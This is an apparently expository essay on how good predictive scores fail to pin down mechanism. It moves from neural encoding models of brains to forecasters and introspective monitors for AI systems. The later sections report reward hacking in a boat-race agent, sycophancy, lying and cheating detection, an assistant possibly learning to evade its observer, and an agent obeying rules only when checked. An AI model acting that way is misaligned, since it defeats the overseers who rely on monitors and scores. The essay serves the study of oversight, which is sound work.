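Suppose a neuron responds to the shape of objects, and a model of it reads only their texture. Let s be the shape signal, which is also the neuron's response, and t the texture signal, and scale both to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In natural photographs the two correlate at 0.95. The best linear prediction of the neuron's response is then

predicted response = 0.95t

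Its FVE, which most regression papers write as R², is 0.95², or about 0.90. Testing prediction on held-out photographs doesn't reveal the problem, because they contain the same correlation as the others.

Now suppose an experimenter makes shape and texture independent, as in the elephant-skinned cat that Bowers and colleagues discuss. The correlation between prediction and response falls to zero. If the researchers keep the old weight, the average squared error is the variance of s plus 0.95² times the variance of t, so

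R² = 1 − (1 + 0.95²) ≈ −0.90

The model now does much worse than guessing the mean because it still makes large predictions from an irrelevant signal. Refitting would set the weight to zero and raise R² only to zero.

Predictions can also fail when the confound only weakens. If shape and texture correlate at r in the new images, the old weight gives R² = 2 × 0.95r − 0.95², which is only about 0.05 when r is 0.5.

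### Simple baselines for language models

Researchers also use the activations of language models to predict brain activity in people who are reading or listening. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three datasets. On one dataset, GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.5 billion weights, accounted for all the variance in brain activity that could be predicted given the noise in the data. Models that predicted the next word better also predicted brain activity better. The researchers took this as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language.

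Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed the same three datasets. One problem was that the earlier study shuffled the data when setting some aside for testing, so sentences from the same passage could end up in both the training and test sets. Brain activity changes slowly, and responses to neighbouring sentences resemble each other partly for reasons unrelated to language.

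To measure the effect, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contained no words, only information about which items were close together in time. On shuffled data, it predicted brain responses about as well as GPT2-XL, or better. When they held out whole passages, sentences or stories instead, the baseline scored zero, as its design guaranteed. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed significantly above the baseline's.

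Hadidi and colleagues then asked what accounted for the rest of GPT2-XL's score. Their second baseline used only position, such as a sentence's place in its passage, and the number of words. For one dataset they added static word vectors, which represent a word by the same list of numbers in every context. They calculated how much of the language model's success a baseline accounts for as

share accounted for = 1 − [R²(both together) − R²(baseline)] / R²(language model)

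For example, suppose the baseline scores 0.07, the language model 0.08, and both together 0.08. The language model adds only 0.01 to the baseline, so the baseline accounts for 1 − 0.01/0.08, or 87.5%, of the language model's score.

The real share was over 85% for people reading short passages. Position and word count alone accounted for over 80% for people reading isolated sentences and nearly 100% for people listening to stories. The last figure is unreliable because the formula divides by the variance that GPT2-XL explained, which was almost zero in that dataset.

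The reanalysis also undermined two of the earlier study's conclusions. Position and word count accounted for over 98% of what an untrained GPT2-XL could predict. This weakens the case some researchers had made, based on untrained language models' surprisingly high scores, that the models' architecture is inherently brain-like. And once Hadidi and colleagues stopped shuffling the data, skill at predicting words no longer correlated significantly with brain scores among models that use context.

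Such a baseline can also capture effects of real language processing. In the dataset of isolated sentences, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning, so a word's position may be a proxy for comprehension. In the closely related *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) found that word senses and sentence structure explained a small additional part of the scores. Hadidi and colleagues warn against extending their result to the whole field. Small, noisy datasets put large models at a disadvantage, and studies with longer, more natural stories often find that models that predict words better also predict brain activity better.

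*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) argues that the link between language models and the brain is genuine. It applies the same test to three networks trained on protein data, with architectures similar to those of language models, and concludes that the match with the brain is specific to human language. It too finds that positional information is key. A network trained on proteins is a weak control for some purposes, because it has never learned what individual words mean. A language model could beat it with static word vectors alone, without processing sentences as people do.

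Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied a much stricter standard to three other datasets. A language model had to predict brain recordings better than simple baselines and the best of several severe controls, such as random features or the model's own features shifted in time. It also had to reproduce the pattern of relations among recording sites, lose the appropriate predictions when Jia removed a particular kind of information, and come close to the level of agreement between brain recordings. No model passed any of these tests, and Jia classified all 146 final comparisons as explained by controls.

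Such a uniform result could mean that the tests can't detect anything, so Jia tried them on known signals. An artificial signal passed all four tests. In one dataset, recordings from one session reproduced the pattern of relations in another session, but in a second dataset, recordings from different people did not reproduce each other's pattern.

Even so, these 146 comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear. One dataset supplied 134 of them, and the largest language model had 1.7 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. Jia used already processed data and says that severe controls may absorb some real language-related signal. A more serious problem is that in an earlier stage of the analysis, the language model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings in only 35 of 414 comparisons, so in most cases there was little predictive success for a confound to explain.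 Jia claims only that prediction scores are not enough to show that language models and brains are alike, not that the two are unrelated. The two peer-reviewed reanalyses, by Hadidi and colleagues and by Schönmann and colleagues, support that conclusion better because they first reproduce the successful predictions and then account for them.

### Brain activity before a word begins

Researchers may know about a confound and still fail to remove it. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein et al., 2022) found that a word's vector predicts a listener's brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before the word begins, and that the effect is stronger for predictable words. Both results seem to show that the brain anticipates the word. This would matter beyond language, because a prominent theory holds that the brain learns by making predictions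 and correcting them (Antonello, 2026, *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*).

In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) reproduced both results in magnetic brain recordings from three people listening to Sherlock Holmes stories. They then ran the same analysis with the sound of the speech in place of the brain recordings. Both results appeared again, even though sound can't make predictions, because neighbouring words are related. The word before "Holmes" is probably "Sherlock", so the vector for "Holmes" carries information about the sound of "Sherlock" and the brain activity it caused.

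Goldstein and colleagues had tried to solve this problem by leaving out pairs of words that occurred more than once, but Schönmann and colleagues found that this doesn't work. They also tried subtracting from each word's vector everything that a linear regression could predict from the previous word's vector, but both results still appeared in the sound. As long as a vector identifies its word, a regression can relearn which sounds tend to come before that word.

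A second dataset, which used computer-generated speech, gives some further support. Predictable words had no clear advantage in either the brain recordings or the sound. But this dataset had far less data per person, which could also explain the missing effect in the brain.

Schönmann and colleagues accept that people anticipate words, for which there is other evidence, but argue that this kind of predictive success can't show it. The sound is a useful control because it contains the regularities of language but lacks the anticipation that researchers wanted to infer.

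### Different features, identical predictions

Underdetermination can remain after researchers have dealt with every confound. Suppose a layer has one unit, a₁, that signals shape and another, a₂, that signals texture, and the best linear prediction of a neuron's response is 3a₁ + a₂. Now take a second layer whose units compute the sum and the difference of these signals:

u₁ = a₁ + a₂ and u₂ = a₁ − a₂

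Neither of its units signals shape alone. But 2u₁ + u₂ = 3a₁ + a₂, so the two layers give the same prediction for every possible image.

This works for any number of units. Let a be an activation, M an invertible matrix (a linear mixing that one can undo), and u = Ma the remixed activation. If the weights w predict a response from a, then the weights (M⁻¹)ᵀw predict it from u:

[(M⁻¹)ᵀw]ᵀu = wᵀM⁻¹Ma = wᵀa

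Any prediction that can be made from one layer can therefore be made from the other. Ordinary regression chooses the weights with the smallest squared error, so it makes the same predictions from both layers if there are enough data to determine the weights. If the network's next layer undoes the mixing, the network's outputs also stay the same.

Researchers often add a penalty on large weights, known as regularisation, to avoid fitting noise. This can make one layer score better than the other. In the example, the squared weights add up to 10 for the first layer and 5 for the second, so the penalty is smaller for the second. But that difference comes from how the features happen to be scaled and mixed, which is no evidence about the brain. The usual penalty is also the same for a layer and its rotated copy, because rotating the activations leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged.

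Because the two layers contain the same information, a researcher can still claim that this information is present. But the fit doesn't support the claim that the brain has a separate unit for shape.

### Can the best predictor be identified as the right model?

Real models are not exact remixings of one another, so with enough data the right one might predict best. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) tested this using model recovery, in which researchers generate data from a known model, have several candidate models predict the data, and check whether the true source predicts best.

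Their data came from a task in which people see three photographs and choose the odd one out. Avitan and Golan took 20 vision models and fitted a linear transformation of each one's activations to 4.5 million human judgments. A fitted model assigns a similarity S to each pair of images, and the probability that image a is the odd one out depends on how similar the other two are:

P(a is odd) = exp(S_bc/T) / [exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)]

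T controls how random the model's choices are. If T is 1, a cat and a dog have a similarity of 2, and a car has a similarity of 0 to both, the model picks the car about 79% of the time. Avitan and Golan adjusted T until each model's answers were as variable as those of people, who agreed with the majority of other participants about 68% of the time.

They then generated artificial judgments from one model, fitted all 20 models from scratch to these judgments, and tested them on new images. They repeated this with each model as the source, using 30 random samples of data for each, for a total of 600 simulated experiments at each dataset size.

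The true source was the best predictor less than 20% of the time with a few thousand judgments, and less than half the time with 100,000. Chance would be 5%, so predictive accuracy was evidence about the source. But even with 4.2 million judgments, a researcher who picked the best predictor would have chosen the wrong model more than 20% of the time.

A model can lose at predicting its own data because it has to relearn its transformation from a limited number of noisy answers, and a rival may reach similar predictions more easily. Avitan and Golan found that the models hardest to recover were those whose arrangement of the images had changed most when they were fitted to people's answers. This makes sense because the fitting procedure penalises large departures from the original activations. The errors were also systematic, with a version of OpenAI's CLIP often predicting other models' data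 best. Giving every model the same number of fitted weights didn't help.

Restricting the transformation made the source easier to identify but made the models worse at predicting human judgments. Researchers who choose the comparison method that predicts best may therefore choose the one that is worst at distinguishing the models.

Avitan and Golan tested only behaviour, and they say it is unknown how large the problem is for brain recordings. The true source was always among their candidates, an important advantage that researchers comparing networks with a brain can't count on. However, their test images came from the same collection as the rest, and they suggest that images chosen to make the models disagree would identify the source more reliably.

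### Equal scores, different representations

Models trained on brain recordings show the same problem. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight digital twins of mouse V1 on the same recordings from three freely moving mice. The twins differed only in the part that processes images. Two of them predicted neural activity almost equally well, with average correlations of 0.527 and 0.533.

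Lima and colleagues then froze each twin and trained a simple linear classifier to read the orientation of striped patterns from its internal activity. Guessing among the eight possible orientations would give 12.5% accuracy. The classifier reached 77.6% on the first twin and 61.4% on the second, which was the slightly better predictor. The two twins were practically identical when the task was to detect a faint target.

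Across all eight designs, however, better prediction generally went with better read-out. The correlation was 0.79 for orientation, 0.88 for detecting the target, and 0.69 for the direction of motion, though the last was not quite statistically significant. Differences in predictive accuracy account for about 62% of the variance in orientation read-out among these designs, so prediction is informative about what a twin represents but leaves considerable room for exceptions. These correlations are rough because they come from only eight designs in one family. A linear classifier also shows only that information is available in a twin, not that the twin uses it to predict neurons.

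Other tests have found errors that scores for single neurons miss. *Beyond Single Neurons* (Liscai, Luconi et al., 2025) examined how a twin's predicted neurons vary together. In a mouse, a few patterns of joint activity account for much of the variance, and the variance of the kth largest pattern is roughly proportional to k^−α. With natural images, α was 1.04 in mice but only 0.82 in the twin. At these rates, the hundredth pattern would have 0.8% of the variance of the first in mice and 2.3% in the twin. The twin's responses are therefore not smooth in the mathematical sense, and slight changes to an image can alter them too abruptly. The twin still predicted single neurons about as well as the best comparable model.

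Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, looked inside Wang and colleagues' mouse digital twin, much as a physiologist would record from an animal. Its recurrent stage, which carries information from one moment to the next, resembled V1 most closely. Its early stages contained units that responded strongly to everything, unlike any cells in the retina. Its readout achieved its accuracy with many specialised feature maps, which Bertram and colleagues consider biologically implausible. They call the network a "partial digital twin".

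The findings about joint activity and early processing show that a model can score high on one kind of measurement and still fail on another. This is a smaller problem for predictive testing than strict underdetermination would be, because recordings of many neurons at once can expose the error in joint activity, and recordings from the retina can help expose the error in early processing.

### Changing the inside while keeping the outputs

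A direct way to study underdetermination is to change a network's mechanism while keeping its behavior the same. *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for doing this.

For example, a tiny network might multiply an input x by a weight w₁ to get a hidden activation, then multiply that by w₂ to get its output, w₁w₂x. Both weights start at 1. Raising both by 0.1 changes their product to 1.21. Raising w₁ by 0.1 and lowering w₂ by 0.1 changes it only to 0.99, and a small correction brings it back to 1. Repeating such steps could lead to w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5. The output would then be the same as at the start for every input, but the hidden activation would have doubled.

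In a large network, Huang and colleagues measure how far the outputs have moved from the original ones:

drift = ½ × average of ‖new outputs − original outputs‖²

The drift starts at its minimum, zero, so a small change δ to the weights produces a drift of approximately ½δᵀHδ. Here H is the Hessian, a table that describes how sharply the drift curves in each direction. In the tiny network, if x² averages 1, the curvature is 2 in the direction that raises both weights together and 0 in the direction that raises one while lowering the other. Directions with almost no curvature make up the approximate null space that gives the method its name.

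The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a trained network and record its outputs on a fixed set of inputs.
2. Find directions in which small changes to the weights barely affect those outputs.
3. Take a small step in one of these directions, either at random or towards a chosen goal, such as making the internal activity as different as possible.
4. Correct the small drift that results with a few steps of ordinary training towards the original outputs.
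5. Repeat, and find the flat directions again when the drift becomes too large, because they change as the weights change.

For a network with 22 million weights, H would have almost 500 trillion entries, so Huang and colleagues never write it out and compute only its effect on particular directions. To steer towards a goal, they find the change to the weights that would serve it best, then shrink each part of that change according to its curvature. They divide a part with curvature λ by 1 + λ/μ, where μ is a chosen threshold. Parts with curvature far below μ barely change, while a part with curvature 99μ shrinks to a hundredth of its size.

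One of their experiments changes a mechanism that researchers understand well. A small recurrent network had to remember the last signal on each of three channels. Each signal could take two values, which made eight possible memories. The trained network stored each memory as a fixed point, a pattern of activity that stays still until a new signal arrives. After a random walk through flat directions, the fixed points were gone. The activity instead kept drifting within eight separate regions, mostly in ways that didn't affect the output. Other walks were steered towards greater differences. They produced networks that solved the ordinary task just as well but recovered less fully when the experimenters disturbed their hidden activity, or lost their memories during long waits.

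They also applied the method to a vision network with 22 million weights that had learned to classify photographs. After they changed the weights by 1.3%, the network's internal representations resembled the original's less than an untrained network's did, yet its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Random changes that reduced accuracy by the same amount left the representations almost the same, so damage alone doesn't explain the difference. On another measure of similarity, the altered network was further from the original than any other trained network in the comparison, but closer than an untrained one.

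Huang and colleagues then took the top model on the Brain-Score neural leaderboard and tried to raise or lower how well it predicted 168 recording sites in macaque IT. Its score ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, but its first answer stayed the same on at least 94% of images. That range of about 0.10 is wider than the range of 0.074 across seven different architectures.

That comparison uses the images and recording sites that guided the steering, so part of the range comes from fitting those data. On held-out images and sites, the range was 0.039, about half the spread between architectures. Even so, if one architecture beats another by 0.03, the difference may reflect which of many nearly equivalent solutions training happened to reach, rather than the architecture.

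### Two ways to earn the same reward

Huang and colleagues also tried preserving an agent's reward instead of its outputs. In their example, a small simulated world called the boat race, the designer wants an agent to travel clockwise around a square track. The agent gets 3 points whenever it enters one of four arrow squares in the right direction and loses 1 point for every move. A lap of the eight-square track earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points, or half a point per move. But an agent can earn the same half a point per move without going around the track, by repeatedly stepping off an arrow square and back onto it, which earns 3 − 2 = 1 point every two moves.

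Huang and colleagues trained ten agents on their actual progress around the track, and all ten learned to race properly. They then steered each agent towards different behaviour while preserving its points. Three ended up exploiting the single arrow and made no net progress.

Here the reward does not fully determine the agent's behaviour, whereas in the earlier experiments the mechanism changed while the outputs stayed nearly fixed. Someone could easily tell these agents apart by watching them, but not from their scores alone.

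The alternatives can also do better than the original. In another task, simulated flies had to find the source of a smell. The original agent headed upwind into the plume, while an altered agent with a similar success rate followed the plume's edge. When the wind changed direction, the altered agent succeeded more than twice as often as the original.

### Would ordinary training reach these solutions?

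One could reply that Huang and colleagues went looking for unusual networks. Many mechanisms may be possible but unlikely, and if ordinary training nearly always finds similar ones, a model that predicts well will usually have the right mechanism.

Some of their own results support this. In the memory task, networks trained from different starting points had representations much like the original's, and only the steered walks went far beyond that range. The altered vision network also differed more from the original than independently trained networks did. Huang and colleagues suggest that standard training methods sample a narrow part of the space of solutions. They also found that the share of flat directions shrank when networks had to distinguish more image classes and grew when the networks were wider. This fits Cao and Yamins's argument that harder tasks leave fewer solutions, and their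 advice to use networks no larger than the task requires. But even the smallest network on the hardest task kept a large share of flat directions.

The reply is strongest when the model and its target learned in similar ways, so it is weaker for brains, which did not learn by adjusting weights to classify a fixed set of photographs. If two artificial networks are similar because their training methods share a bias, their similarity doesn't show that an animal must solve the task the same way.

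It also doesn't affect much of the other evidence. The 20 vision models that Avitan and Golan compared were trained in the ordinary way, as were the mouse twins with equal scores and different read-outs. Even the random walk in the memory task replaced fixed points with drifting activity, though it went no further from the original than independently trained networks do. A mechanism can therefore change while similarity scores stay within the normal range.

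The ten agents in the boat race learned to race because Huang and colleagues trained them on real progress, and three of them became exploiters only after deliberate steering. But the researchers report that an agent trained only on the points discovers the exploit without help. How often training reaches an unwanted solution therefore depends on what it rewards, and similar networks trained on one signal are poor evidence about what another signal would produce.

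## What does an AI that forecasts another AI's behaviour tell an overseer?

To build a behaviour forecaster, an overseer trains a second network on the target model's inputs and outputs, then tests it on held-out inputs. The overseer usually cares about one property of the output, such as whether the target refuses a request or abandons a correct answer when a user objects, so the forecaster rarely has to predict the whole text.

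Call an input x, the target's recorded output y, and the probability that the forecaster gives to that output p(y | x). Training usually adjusts the forecaster's weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −average of log p(y | x)

If the target refuses a certain request 90% of the time, a forecaster that gives refusal a probability of 0.5 has an average log loss of 0.69 on that request (using natural logarithms). The loss is 0.47 at a probability of 0.99 and reaches its minimum of 0.33 at 0.9. Training therefore teaches the forecaster to match the target's probabilities, however inconsistent the target is.

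The target appears in this formula only as y. One model might refuse bomb-making requests because it has worked out that they are dangerous, while another refuses any request containing the word "bomb". If the training inputs never include an innocent question about bath bombs, both models produce the same records, so the same forecaster fits both and an overseer can't tell from the records which mechanism produced them. The loss also doesn't constrain how the forecaster reaches its answer or what it predicts for inputs unlike those in training.

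### This model or AI models in general?

A forecaster can also score well by knowing how AI assistants usually behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how much of a forecast is specific to the model being forecast. They ran 12 models through nine tests of behaviour such as bias, cheating and lying under pressure. The sycophancy test, for example, measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when challenged, in each of many exam subjects. They then correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones.

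When models were asked how they would behave, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their measured behaviour. Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. A control baseline that used the average measured behaviour of the other models, without consulting the target, reached 0.53. Models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

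The baseline's success varies greatly between behaviours. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation that is specific to a model as

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the target's behaviour and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. The share was about 0.04 for which exam subjects are hard for a model, and reached about 0.97 for whether it follows a company's policies during long tasks. A general theory of AI assistants is therefore almost all an overseer needs to predict which subjects are hard, but it is almost useless for predicting whether the model follows the policies.

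### Self-prediction against cross-prediction

A model might be the best forecaster of its own behaviour if it has privileged access, meaning it can use information that no outsider has. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced the standard test for this in *Looking Inward*. They trained one model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, then compared how well the two predicted the first model's behaviour on new tasks.

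The questions were about simple properties of an answer the model would give, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while OpenAI's more capable GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

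Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a different model, with no new questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. The researchers suggest that the model simulates its answer internally, then identifies the property it was asked to predict.

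The advantage disappeared on the tasks most like oversight. Models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. On predicting whether Llama would change its answer under a user's influence, Llama scored 74.5% and GPT-4o scored 76.5%. Binder and colleagues also point out that anyone who wants to know the second character of a model's answer can run the model.

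Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked whether privileged access extends to a model's internal workings. Their training objective is the same cross-entropy loss, except that y is now the result of an analysis of the target instead of its ordinary output. They used three kinds of result:

- a description of the inputs that strongly activate a particular direction in the target's activations
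- the effect of copying part of an activation from one input, such as "Rome is the capital of", into the processing of another, such as "Paris is the capital of"
- the effect of deleting a hint from a multiple-choice question

In the second task, a model predicts the outcome of an intervention inside a network. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, predicted the exact outcome for itself 64.0% of the time, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B did so for Qwen 54.1% of the time. Llama scored 48.6% on itself, and Qwen scored 41.7% on Llama. Each model therefore predicted interventions on its own internals better than the other model did. But when Li and colleagues withheld the copied activation, Qwen's score on itself fell only to 59.9%, so it could predict most outcomes from the sentence and the location of the change.

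Similarity to the target seems to help a model describe it. Li and colleagues scored each description by how well it let another model predict the target's activity, on a scale where 100 is a perfect correlation. The target, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 45.1 when describing itself, and the slightly older Llama-3-8B scored 44.6. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 39.5 at first, but 45.2 after the researchers trained a mapping to align its activations with the target's. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets results of this kind as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own learned abstractions, but not that it is explicitly aware of its own processing.

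With the hints, the other model sometimes predicted the target better than the target predicted itself. Qwen exactly predicted the effect of removing a hint from Llama's question 33.1% of the time, compared with 18.2% for Llama itself. Li and colleagues still see privileged access here, because each model explained itself better than it explained the other. That is a reasonable argument about the models, but an overseer has one target and wants the best forecaster of it, which in this case was Qwen, the more capable model.

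### Replications and failures in 2026

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Would this change your answer?*, using nearly the same two models and a wider range of behaviour. They had an AI agent search real conversations for unexpected responses, edit the prompts, and measure whether the behaviour changed. They then trained Qwen and Llama to predict the effects of such edits, each on itself and on the other, with about 24,000 examples in each case. A model trained to predict itself never did better than the other model trained to predict it. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from Li and colleagues'. The effect Li and colleagues found may be fragile, or a model may need much more data before it can use privileged access on such varied questions.

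*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that, in its set-ups, a linear probe matched the model's own performance. The probe read only the input embeddings, which are the numbers that represent the text before the first layer processes it. Beating one outside model is therefore weak evidence of privileged access, since a much simpler predictor may do as well.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the strongest recent result in favour. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about itself in a separate "observer" role, which shares the model's weights but is rewarded only for accuracy. They tested how well the observer detected sycophancy, lies, cheating on programming tasks and similar behaviour, using AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random case of the behaviour above a random case without it (0.5 is chance). The observer averaged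 0.907, while two larger outside models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647.

That gap probably exaggerates the benefit of sharing weights. Another outside model scored 0.828 without such training, only by reading the transcripts, so the two trained outsiders don't show how well an outsider can do. The evaluation sets also vary in size, and the one for cheating has only 40 cases. The paper does not settle whether its observer introspects or merely models the assistant's behaviour.

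### When the forecaster and the target share a mechanism

Training a model to forecast itself also changes its behaviour, so it may learn to describe how it behaved before the training, as Blandfort and Pawar observed. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a way to reduce the problem. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answers would change without a certain cue, using labels from its original behaviour, and added a penalty for drifting away from that behaviour. The behaviour still drifted somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% and 82% of the time in two tests of sycophancy and 63% of the time in a test of refusals. Without the penalty, explanations matched the old behaviour better.

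Guo and colleagues then copied activations from the network's processing of one input into its processing of another, at many layers and positions, and measured how far each change shifted the answer and how far it shifted the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. This is much better evidence about mechanism than any accuracy score, because it indicates that the explanation depends on some of the same internal activity as the answer.

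A forecast can come from the right mechanism without describing it. Running a deterministic program a second time predicts its output without explaining how the code works. If a model forecasts its own behaviour by partly simulating its answer, the overseer learns what the model will do and perhaps which cue matters, but not how the cue affects the answer.

An observer that shares the assistant's mechanism may also share its faults. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* warns that misalignment in the assistant could spread to the observer. An outside forecaster is less exposed to this danger, even if it is less accurate. The paper also recommends against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade them.

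### Scoring explanations by the predictions they allow

So far the forecasters have mostly returned answers or probabilities. A model can also explain its behaviour in words, and researchers can test the explanation by giving it to someone who has to predict what the model will do next. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and then infers how the model would answer altered versions of the question. The main score is

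precision = correct inferences / altered questions for which the explanation implies an answer

GPT-4's answer to one question was that a bacon sandwich would be hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 gave the opposite one. Precision, the share of such expectations that match the model's answers, was about 80% across yes-or-no questions. Precision was unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations, so training models to give explanations that people like may not make the explanations more informative.

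Precision alone doesn't show that the explanation helped, since the reader might have guessed correctly without it. The protocol in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has a predictor answer first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the same comparison into a score:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

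If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age. The models' explanations of their own answers gave gains of 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This is evidence for some kind of self-knowledge, although Li and colleagues' results suggest that a closely related model might have done just as well.

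Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

This kind of test catches explanations that lead to wrong predictions, but a false explanation can pass it. Chen and colleagues use the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can fly. Suppose the model actually says yes to every question of the form "Can X fly?", whether or not X is a bird. Researchers then ask it about sparrows, penguins and ostriches. Without the explanation, a sensible reader expects yes, no and no, and gets one right. With it, the reader expects yes each time and gets all three right. Precision and gain are both 100%, even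 though the explanation is false.

Asking whether pigs can fly would expose the error, but the rules for precision exclude that question because "all birds can fly" implies nothing about pigs. Testing on other animals would help, though an overseer who only asks about birds loses nothing by believing the explanation. Another model might store a separate "yes" for every animal instead of applying one rule to all of them, and no question about animals would distinguish these two mechanisms.

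Karvonen and colleagues avoid the problem by defining an explanation as a testable claim about behaviour, not about the model's internal computation. In one of their cases, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30. This intervention on the input supports the causal claim that the names contributed to the error. On Woodward's account, showing what would happen if things were different is enough for explanation, but the experiment does not show how the names have that effect inside the network.

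### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Overseers also want to know about behaviour that never appears in testing. A company might test a model on 1,000 requests and then receive billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk by extrapolation, using a fitted line instead of a second network. For each test request they measure the probability p that it produces the unwanted behaviour, which may be tiny but is rarely zero. They convert it to a score:

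score = −log(−log p)

Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores in a large sample follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the score of the riskiest 1 in n requests rises linearly with log n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 requests produces the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The straight line implies that it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although a test of 1,000 requests would probably never have shown it.

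Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested 100 to 1,000 requests and used the results to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

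The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts missed by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So the method is usually informative but occasionally very wrong, and those large errors matter a lot if the behaviour is catastrophic. Ten scores is a small number, and the test may not reach far enough into the tail to show its shape.

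*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a related forecast, the chance that at least one of n future requests is riskier than a chosen limit:

chance = 1 − (share of requests below the limit)ⁿ

If 1 request in 10,000 exceeds the limit, the chance that at least one of 10,000 does so is 63%.

Neither forecast requires an explanation of why the behaviour occurs, but both assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Attackers who learn from their failures would break that assumption, and so would an update to the model. Unlike the fitted line, an explanation of what triggers the behaviour could show which changes matter.

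### The proposal for a non-agentic forecaster

An ambitious proposal of this kind combines prediction with explanation. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies should put less effort into agents, which pursue goals, and more into Scientist AI, which would have no goals in the world. One part of the system would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability of harm before an agent acts, with the action going ahead only if the estimate is low enough.

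The system would not rely on a single best theory. In the standard Bayesian form, it would average over theories according to how probable they are given the data:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose that two theories fit an agent's record equally well. The first, that the agent always follows its rules, has a probability of 95%. The second, that it follows them only when it expects a check, has a probability of 5%. If the second is true, the agent has an 80% chance of causing harm in the present case. The probability of harm averaged over both theories is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%, and a cautious guardrail might block the action at that level of risk. An ordinary forecaster that used only the first theory would have estimated no risk.

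This handles underdetermination better than choosing the best predictor, but doesn't remove it. Both theories fit the record equally well, so the record can't change the ratio of their probabilities. The 5% comes entirely from the prior, which is how probable each theory was before the data. If the prior gave the second theory 0.1% instead, the action would be allowed.

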